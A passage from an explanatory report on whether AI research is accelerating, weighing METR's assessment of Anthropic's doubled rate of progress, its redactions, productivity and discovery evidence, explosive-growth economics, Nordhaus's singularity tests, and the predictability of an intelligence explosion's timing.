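The division may partly reflect what each group sees at work. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, but they acknowledged that people who already believe strongly in rapid progress often leave academia to join companies. Some of the more sceptical participants said that companies also have a financial reason to exaggerate. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a person's reputation.

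The interviews cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. They found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement or through a training programme in AI safety. They also held the interviews in August and September 2025, before any of the models in these tests came out.

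## Is AI progress speeding up now, and is AI the cause?

The best public evidence on both questions comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably the main reason. Outsiders can partly check the claim about speed, but they can check much less of the claim about the cause because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

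### What METR measured

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not try those models itself.

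Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if the instructions are clear and someone can grade the result. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. A single test is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. An index can join easy and hard tests into one long scale if some models have taken both. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph in several ways, Anthropic's scores on that graph have recently risen by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate,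 the earlier rate was about 15 points a year.

| Estimate | Speed-up factor since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The 95 percent interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or scale. The scale matters a great deal because building such an index requires an assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. If the hardest tasks are far apart on the scale, a model that starts to pass them gains many points, and recent progress looks fast. If they are close together, the same results look like slower progress. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption produces the range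 from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right, so there is less and less data at the top of the scale.

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

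### A steeper slope or a single jump?

Anthropic's Mythos models, which first appeared in spring 2026, scored far above the company's earlier models. A jump like that can look like a faster rate of progress. Suppose models usually gain 15 points a year, and one year a company also moves to a much larger type of model, which adds 10 points once. That year's gain is 25 points, so progress appears about 1.7 times as fast, but the next year's gain is 15 again.

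The difference also matters for whether AI is the cause. Mythos could hardly have helped build itself, so any help it gave would show up as a steeper slope after the jump.

Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) But the unreleased models kept improving quickly after Mythos, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. Brinsa adds that Anthropic progressed slowly for a time before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is.

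The evidence that Anthropic has sped up at all is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has sped up by a factor of two. All these estimates are above 1, but at the bottom of the range the speedup would be negligible.

### From speed to cause

METR could publish only part of its reasoning about the cause, and that part relies heavily on ruling out other explanations. The most obvious one is that Anthropic began to increase its computing power for training more quickly, and METR is confident that this did not happen. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. It judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but it calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty.

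Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI "have been redacted".

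For a doubling in the rate of progress, "80 percent of the acceleration" can be converted into a speed-up factor in two ways. If the causes add, AI supplies 80 percent of the extra progress, and AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If they multiply, AI alone would have made it 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast, and everything else another 1.15 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put AI's effect at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which was so much higher than they had expected that they moved their forecasts earlier.

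### Who gets the credit for more chips?

Growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments could have sped up even if growth in training compute has not. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the gap between the two is large. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, and their company has a strong incentive to give them three times as many chips.

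Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of their combined effect. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by this share attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI itself, which is a speed-up by a factor of only about 1.36.

This assumes that Anthropic can get more compute without paying a higher price for each additional chip. In practice it may have to take chips away from training or from paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The formula supports that figure. If costs rose that steeply, Anthropic's compute would grow much less than its researchers' productivity, so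 most of the credit would go to AI.

But if Anthropic added the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is indirectly responsible for the chips' effect too. The figures of 80 and 44 percent could then both be correct. The 80 percent would measure how much slower Anthropic would have been without AI, and the 44 percent how much AI achieved apart from the extra chips. The lower figure is the relevant one for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which would have to continue without extra chips.

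### The redactions and the incentives

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal.

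Anthropic has refused to give the redacted parts of METR's report even to a British parliamentary committee. The head of Anthropic's British and Irish business wrote to the committee's chair on 4 December. The letter, White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly accepts the report's conclusions and acknowledges that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Even full publication might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

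METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR faces a less visible pressure too, because it needs companies to give it access again, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could jeopardise that access.

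Anthropic has incentives to report both a larger and a smaller speedup from AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing for what could be the largest public share sale ever. Investors may pay more for a company whose products are improving ever faster. But a doubling of the rate of progress because of AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which gives the company a reason to report a smaller speedup.

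Anthropic's published statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though less than twofold so far. In an unpublished version of that report, according to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This makes it less likely that Anthropic simply exaggerated the number for investors.

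### Time horizons and an earlier acceleration

METR's better-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR put the horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 4 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 14 and a half hours. That is an average doubling time of about four and a half months. The horizon is much shorter if the system has to be more reliable. For an 80 percent success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about an hour.

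METR previously estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed some faulty ones at the start of 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. By these estimates, the rate nearly doubled, from 1.7 doublings a year to 3.3.

That acceleration began around 2024, when the best systems could do only short pieces of research work, so AI can hardly have been its main cause. The post links it to reinforcement learning and predicts that progress will slow once this training takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A company can raise that share from 1 percent to 50 percent only once. The newer acceleration may also not be evidence of a feedback loop, because an effective new method can double the rate of progress for a few years without one.

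Time horizons are becoming less useful as a check. To measure a one-month horizon, METR needs both tasks that take a skilled person a month and good estimates of how long people take to do them.

### From activity to research output

Companies also publish figures on how much their staff do with AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

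Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. When code takes less effort to write, people also write programs that would not have been worth the effort before, so the additional code is probably less valuable on average. Tom's Hardware adds that nobody has audited the company's figures, which were published days after the company filed to go public.

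Kwa (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argues that under standard economic models the number still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. In these models, more code helps, but the other parts of the job limit how much. For example, if code had a weight of one third in research output and everything else stayed the same, eight times as much code would double the output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and says that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

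Self-reported productivity is no more reliable. In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey used in an earlier Anthropic risk report because it was small, had crude answer options and counted a missing answer as a no.

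The meaning of such answers is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes interpreting an earlier claim of a fourfold gain strictly, to mean that Anthropic would find AI as useful as having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, but without AI. The article considers a gain that large very unlikely.

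Controlled trials would normally settle the question, but they have become difficult to run. In METR's earlier trials, developers chose tasks, and METR randomly decided which ones they could do with AI. In a newer trial, METR (2026) found that developers held back tasks that would take AI two hours but take them twenty, because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand, so the trial missed the largest gains from AI.

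A twelvefold gain in personal speed can be consistent with a twofold gain in the company's progress. Cotra works backwards from the doubling. Progress comes from better software and more training compute, and only the software part has sped up. If each used to contribute half, software must now improve three times as fast to double the total (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). Cotra allows for a software speed-up of two to three times. Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour has grown faster, labour must grow by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra arrives at a gain of about ten times, close to what staff reported.

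The match is less impressive if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute rose in step with labour. Compute and labour would then each only have to triple for software to improve three times as fast, and the poll's twelvefold answer would be much too high.

### From well-specified tasks to research as a whole

The clearest gains are on tasks a computer can grade. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and an unreleased version of Mythos made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes the same pattern in software engineering ("SWE"). It forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will manage half of the tasks that take people years, provided the results are easy to check and the work requires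 little new thinking.

Even in programming, passing a benchmark's tests can be misleading. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study of code that AI agents had written for a standard benchmark. The code passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

Research also requires someone to choose the question, decide which results to believe and know when to give up on an idea. The agents that attempted whole research projects in the summer of 2026 were weak at these tasks. METR's assessment of Anthropic is consistent with this. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

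A lab can gain a lot from AI that does only the gradable parts of its work, but the work left to people limits the gain. METR's doubling shows that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks faster than they used to, but not that they are improving at the same rate at choosing research questions. METR says the link between its figures and wider abilities is uncertain.

### From one doubling to a rate that keeps rising

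METR compared the rate of progress before and after October 2025. Two rates can show that progress sped up, but not that it will keep speeding up. If the rate doubled once and then stayed constant, a graph of the index would show a steeper straight line after the change.

Even that steeper line would take growing help from AI. Suppose that hiring used to double research labour every year, which was just enough to keep progress steady as ideas got harder to find. If progress goes twice as fast, ideas also get harder to find twice as fast, so labour has to quadruple every year. Hiring still supplies one doubling, so the boost from AI must double every year to supply the other. If the boost stayed at tenfold, progress would gradually fall back to its old rate. For progress to keep accelerating, the boost would have to grow faster still.

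Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines how the assessment changes the evidence for each link in the feedback loop. Better models increased research labour far more than Davidson had expected. The additional labour raised total research effort, without an obvious shortage of compute. That effort seems to have produced slightly more progress than expected, partly because reinforcement learning made progress easier for a while. Davidson took this as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion but concluded that it "still could go either way".

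The second inference depends on the supply of chips. Davidson reasons that a severe compute bottleneck would have prevented the doubling, since only labour had grown faster. If Anthropic also greatly increased its experiment compute, the doubling is not evidence against a severe bottleneck.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is important if correct, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts Anthropic removed.

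Any measure of AI that adds up companies or types of task can also mislead, because the total can speed up even if none of its parts do. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would have raised the total's growth rate even if neither company had sped up.

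### Measurements that would show self-sustaining acceleration

METR or someone else would have to repeat the measurement several times, with the same method chosen in advance, to show that progress keeps getting faster without faster growth in staff or compute. Suppose the speed-up factor, always compared with the period before October 2025, rose from 2 to 3 and then to 4.5 in successive years, while hiring and compute kept to their old trends. That would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A factor that stayed at 2 would suggest a faster but steady pace. Smaller changes, such as a rise from 2 to 2.5, would be hard to detect with an uncertainty interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8.

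The tests would have to be hard enough that the best models still fail many of them, and some should measure judgment as well as execution. Researchers could also count results outside the labs. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have begun to look at public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security for signs that discoveries are coming faster, according to METR's *Notes*.

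Researchers also need to know what went into the progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular measurements of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A compute breakdown that separated experiments from training would do much to settle the dispute between METR's figure of 80 percent and Tadepalli's of 44 percent. Anthropic has not always been willing to have such figures checked. Halfway through METR's visit, it dropped a planned review of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

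Knowing when researchers got access to each model would help identify the cause. METR recorded when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which can be long before its public release. If AI is driving the acceleration, progress should speed up some time after researchers get a much better model, and this should happen again with later models. If progress speeds up before they get the model, something else is responsible.

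The most direct test would be an experiment on whole teams, which could not hold back individual tasks as the developers in METR's trial did. A company could randomly assign some teams to use last year's models for a few months, then compare their discoveries with those of the other teams. The teams with older models would presumably fall behind, which is the main reason to doubt that a company racing its competitors would agree to the experiment.

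## Would faster AI research speed up science and the economy?

Ulam's 1958 sentence was about human affairs in general, not one industry. Anthropic's models could keep improving at twice their old pace for years without changing how quickly people cure diseases or build houses. For the acceleration to spread, AI has to be good at work other than its own development, scientists have to test new ideas about as fast as AI produces them, and businesses have to use the results.

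MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total mental work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. If AI does 1 percent of the world's research and its contribution grows tenfold a year, while the human contribution grows by 4 percent, total effort rises by 13 percent in the first year, 83 percent in the second and more than fivefold in the third.

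The example assumes that AI can replace people in every part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some fields to speed up more than others. Mathematics and computational biology can advance through reasoning and simulation, but particle physics and drug development need slow or expensive experiments.

### The case for explosive growth

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. In their model, as summarised in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but bottlenecks may prevent this.

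Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises more than 30 percent above its previous record. That is about ten times the usual rate. Their main argument is that an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. If AI could do people's jobs, the economy could build workers too. Output would then be

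Y = A × K^κ,

where A is now the general level of technology, K is the stock of machines, including those that run AI workers, and κ (kappa) is how strongly output responds to more machines. Technology improves through research, which gets harder as in the research production function. Growth is hyperbolic if r + κ is above 1, where r is the returns ratio for the whole economy.

Erdil and Besiroglu put r at about 0.32 for the United States, far below the estimates for software. Research alone could not sustain an acceleration at that value, but growth could still accelerate if κ exceeds 0.68. If κ is 0.9, for example, doubling the machines multiplies output by 1.87, and doubling research spending eventually makes technology 1.25 times as good. Together they multiply output by 2.33. Since twice the inputs produce more than twice the output, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

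Explosive growth might not require better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough hardware to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. If AI software used that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30 percent a year just by adding machines and AI workers. A single wave of automation could also produce explosive growth temporarily: if it raised output tenfold over eight years, growth would average 33 percent a year during that period.

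"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" considers nine objections and finds none decisive. Regulation could prevent explosive growth, for example, but would probably require lasting global cooperation. The paper puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warns that this estimate applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

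### Weak links

These results depend on AI being able to do most or all jobs. Suppose developing a drug takes 100 months, of which researchers spend 90 on analysis and design and 10 waiting for trial results. If AI makes the analysis and design instantaneous, the drug still takes 10 months. As in AI research, the remaining step limits the speedup, in this case to tenfold, until someone shortens the trial.

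Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold speedup in analysis and design, which cuts the drug's development time to 19 months. A hundredfold speedup cuts it to 10.9 months. If the proportions were reversed, with 10 months of thinking and 90 months of trials, even instantaneous thinking would make the process only 1.1 times as fast. People whose work AI has taken over can sometimes speed up the remaining work, for example by laying bricks, but they can't shorten the time a patient takes to respond to a treatment.

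Economists call such tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti combine the output Y_i of each task i in an unweighted version of the formula for compute and labour,

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is necessary. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would still only equal the output of the remaining task. The drug project is the case where σ is 0.5. The formula then becomes 1/Y = Σ 1/Y_i, which simply adds up the time that each stage takes.

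Computing is the best historical evidence that weak links limit growth. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. The American economy nevertheless kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, gave the general rule that growth may rise very rapidly if information can easily replace other inputs or if consumers readily switch to information products. Otherwise, further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering to the economy.

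Automation matters even when there are weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. (Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used.) Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at any given task, so automating a task brings gains for decades.

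Jones and Tonetti then simulated a future in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic". Both simulations base their pace of automation on history, so they do not cover AI that learns most jobs within a few years.

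The two sides therefore disagree less about the eventual outcome than about how long the last tasks will take. The delay may not apply to harm, however. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking a single link can do great damage. A criminal could use AI that excels only at software to attack the financial system, long before most of the economic benefits arrive.

### Nordhaus's tests

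Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as a time when growth passes 20 percent a year. He proposed seven tests of whether the United States was approaching one.

| What Nordhaus examined | Sign of an approaching singularity | His finding in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | a shift towards industries with fast productivity growth | no such shift |
| Productivity | faster growth | a slight slowdown since 1949 |
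| Capital's share of income | a rise towards 100 percent | a rise of almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | an ever faster fall | a fall of 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s, then 0.5 percent |
| Capital relative to output | a rapid rise | a slow fall |
| Information technology's share of capital | a rise towards 100 percent | a slow rise |
| Real wages | faster growth | 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s, then 1.1 percent |

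Only two of Nordhaus's tests were positive, those for capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock, and both shares were rising slowly. In his model, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income, which would happen around 2100 on the trend since 2000. Information technology would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, though he called such projections primitive. They also assume that the shares will keep rising at a steady pace, but a self-reinforcing process would change that pace.

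Nordhaus revised the tests in 2021 and reached the same conclusion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of them every month: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. The lab dropped two others because they were hard to measure. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, which might rise while companies build machines and then fall as each machine produces more. It added other measures, such as interest rates and energy use.

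On 1 July 2026 the lab counted two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. It saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab rated growth in output and productivity as neutral. It compares recent values with the level its trend line had reached in 2010, so an indicator can count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise at its old pace.

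Capital's share is also difficult to interpret. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. But Haver Analytics notes that the official calculation includes customs duties, which go to the government rather than to workers or owners. A recent surge in duties has lowered labour's measured share. After removing such taxes, Haver Analytics found no sign up to early 2026 that AI had reduced labour's share.

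### Have discoveries come faster?

Discoveries should speed up before the economy does. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026), Cunningham and Rush looked for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026, using public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

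Reports of security flaws accelerated most clearly. The last column of the table shows METR's counts for part of 2026 as a yearly rate.

| Software | Flaws in all of 2025 | Flaws in 2026, with the date of the count | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
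| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

Researchers credited AI with finding at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but only about 1 percent of Microsoft's. People may use AI without mentioning it, or they may be searching harder because they fear that attackers have it. Danger also doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of reported flaws. In a security company's count that METR cites, reported flaws rose by 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while flaws that attackers were known to exploit rose by 10 percent. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so that gap may narrow.

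METR found that mathematics had probably sped up too, but this finding was less certain. Mathematicians posted 743 new papers in combinatorics in July 2026, about twice the monthly average for 2025, but a count of papers does not measure their value. Lists of famous open problems are a better guide to which results are important, though the lists are short. In 2026, AI helped to solve two problems and half of another from such lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which turned out to be false. On one of the lists, 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green, people had solved just under two a year since 2019.

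METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series of algorithmic progress it examined. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, the record kept falling, but the five contributions credited to AI made up a fairly small part of the improvement. METR finds the lack of acceleration somewhat puzzling, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January 2026 that a simple AI model, run at trivial cost, improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible explanation is that companies keep their best methods secret, so that a private acceleration like Anthropic's would hardly appear in public records.

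One of the seven series, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since changed much faster. It describes how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger, and six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that in autumn 2026 OpenAI used AI to lower it from about 2.371 to 2.25, a drop roughly fifty times as large, and to prove that it can go no lower. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open in METR's data, was also proved with AI in November.

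These results are strong evidence of what AI can do where a computer can check a proof, but weaker evidence about fields where researchers have to test ideas in the physical world. Even the matrix result may not speed up ordinary software soon, because the exponent describes how the number of operations increases as matrices grow without limit.

### Productivity and growth in late 2026

American productivity, measured as output per hour in nonfarm businesses, grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. An annual rate shows how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. The actual rise over the quarter was about 1.2 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated the annual rate at 3.6 percent, and the previous quarter's rate was 2.1 percent (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised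 sharply higher*).

Longer periods are more informative. Productivity was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. Growth is therefore faster than before the pandemic, but only back to about its long-run average. Output per hour doubles in about 29 years at 2.4 percent a year, whereas world output would double in less than three years at Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 30 percent.

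The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Such swings are normal. Growth was 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

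Part of the recent growth comes from building AI rather than using it. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, by the first official estimate, investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever uses it productively.

Some economists think the use of AI is already raising productivity. According to Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told clients in early 2026 that information and communication companies had increased their output while employing fewer people. He took this to mean that AI was contributing a lot to productivity. But these companies are among the first to adopt AI and also profit from the boom in selling it, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Forecasts of how much AI will contribute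 to the whole economy over the next decade vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth and another that it will add 0.7, which is still tiny compared with explosive growth.

### The lag between invention and use

Personal computers were widespread for years before they did much for productivity. Growth picked up only when companies reorganised their work around them. Much of the American revival of the 1990s came from shops that used computers to manage deliveries and stock, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist* in The Nightly. The article also cites a study in which executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in productivity.

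With a lag like this, ordinary productivity figures are poor evidence against a later acceleration. But people can also use the lag to explain away any disappointing figure, unless they say which early signs they expect. If AI follows the path of computers, productivity should rise first in businesses that have redesigned their work around AI, while companies that only bought subscriptions should gain little.

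AI itself might shorten the lag by helping companies reorganise, but people still have to approve new drugs, build factories and change how they work. If AI research sped up as much as GovAI's scenario allows, with years of progress in a few months, most of that progress could happen before it appeared in national statistics. Nordhaus's tests would then be useful for confirming an economic singularity but would give little warning of an intelligence explosion.

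## When would human prediction fail?

People could fail to predict a singularity in three ways. They might not know when AI progress will speed up, recognise that it is already speeding up, or foresee what the faster progress will lead to. Each failure can happen without the others. For example, economists often recognise a recession only months after it has begun, although they know fairly well what recessions do to employment. Not knowing the date is the easiest failure to live with. To build houses that can withstand an earthquake, people need to know what earthquakes do to buildings, but they don't need to know when the next one will come.

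### Not knowing when

In the worked example with ε = 0.39, the growth equation puts the blow-up exactly 16.65 months after the start. Li and colleagues asked how far chance could move that date. In their model, improvements arrive one at a time and at random. Each multiplies software quality by the same factor, and better software makes the next improvement likely to come sooner. The chance of an improvement on any given day does not depend on how long researchers have waited for it.

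The spread of possible dates depends on the size of the improvements. The table compares four sizes. In every case software quality initially grows at the same average rate, equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Average months until the blow-up | Range from 5th to 95th percentile | Chance of a blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
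| 10 percent | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7 percent |
| doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14 percent |
| tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20 percent |

If every improvement is a doubling, the first takes 4.5 months on average, the second 3.4, the third 2.6, and so on. The first wait makes up almost a quarter of the average total and has a 5 percent chance of lasting more than 13.5 months. If every improvement is 1 percent, the first wait averages only two days, and unusually long and short waits mostly cancel out over hundreds of improvements.

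Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because research has no natural unit of improvement. Real progress probably mixes many small gains with a few large ones. Li and colleagues prove that such a mixture makes the timing less predictable than equal improvements would, given the same average date.

In this model, the uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks in months as the event approaches, but stays the same in proportion to the time left. After the first doubling, each later wait averages 0.76 times the corresponding wait at the start, so the rest of the process is a smaller copy of the whole. The 5–95 percent range for the remaining time therefore always runs from about 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. That range is 9.7 to 31.9 months when the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, and 2.1 to 7.1 months when it has fallen to one month. In both cases, the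 late end is 3.3 times as far away as the early end.

A forecaster who followed this process would keep changing the date. The first estimate would be 19 months from the start. If the first doubling came after one month, the estimate would drop to 15.5 months, but if it came after nine months, the estimate would rise to 23.5. Between improvements, the expected date would move one day later for every day that passed.

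Planners would therefore do better to track the doubling time than the date. If improvements come as doublings, a government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95 percent chance of being ready has to begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The worked example starts at 4.5 months, which is too late to meet that target.

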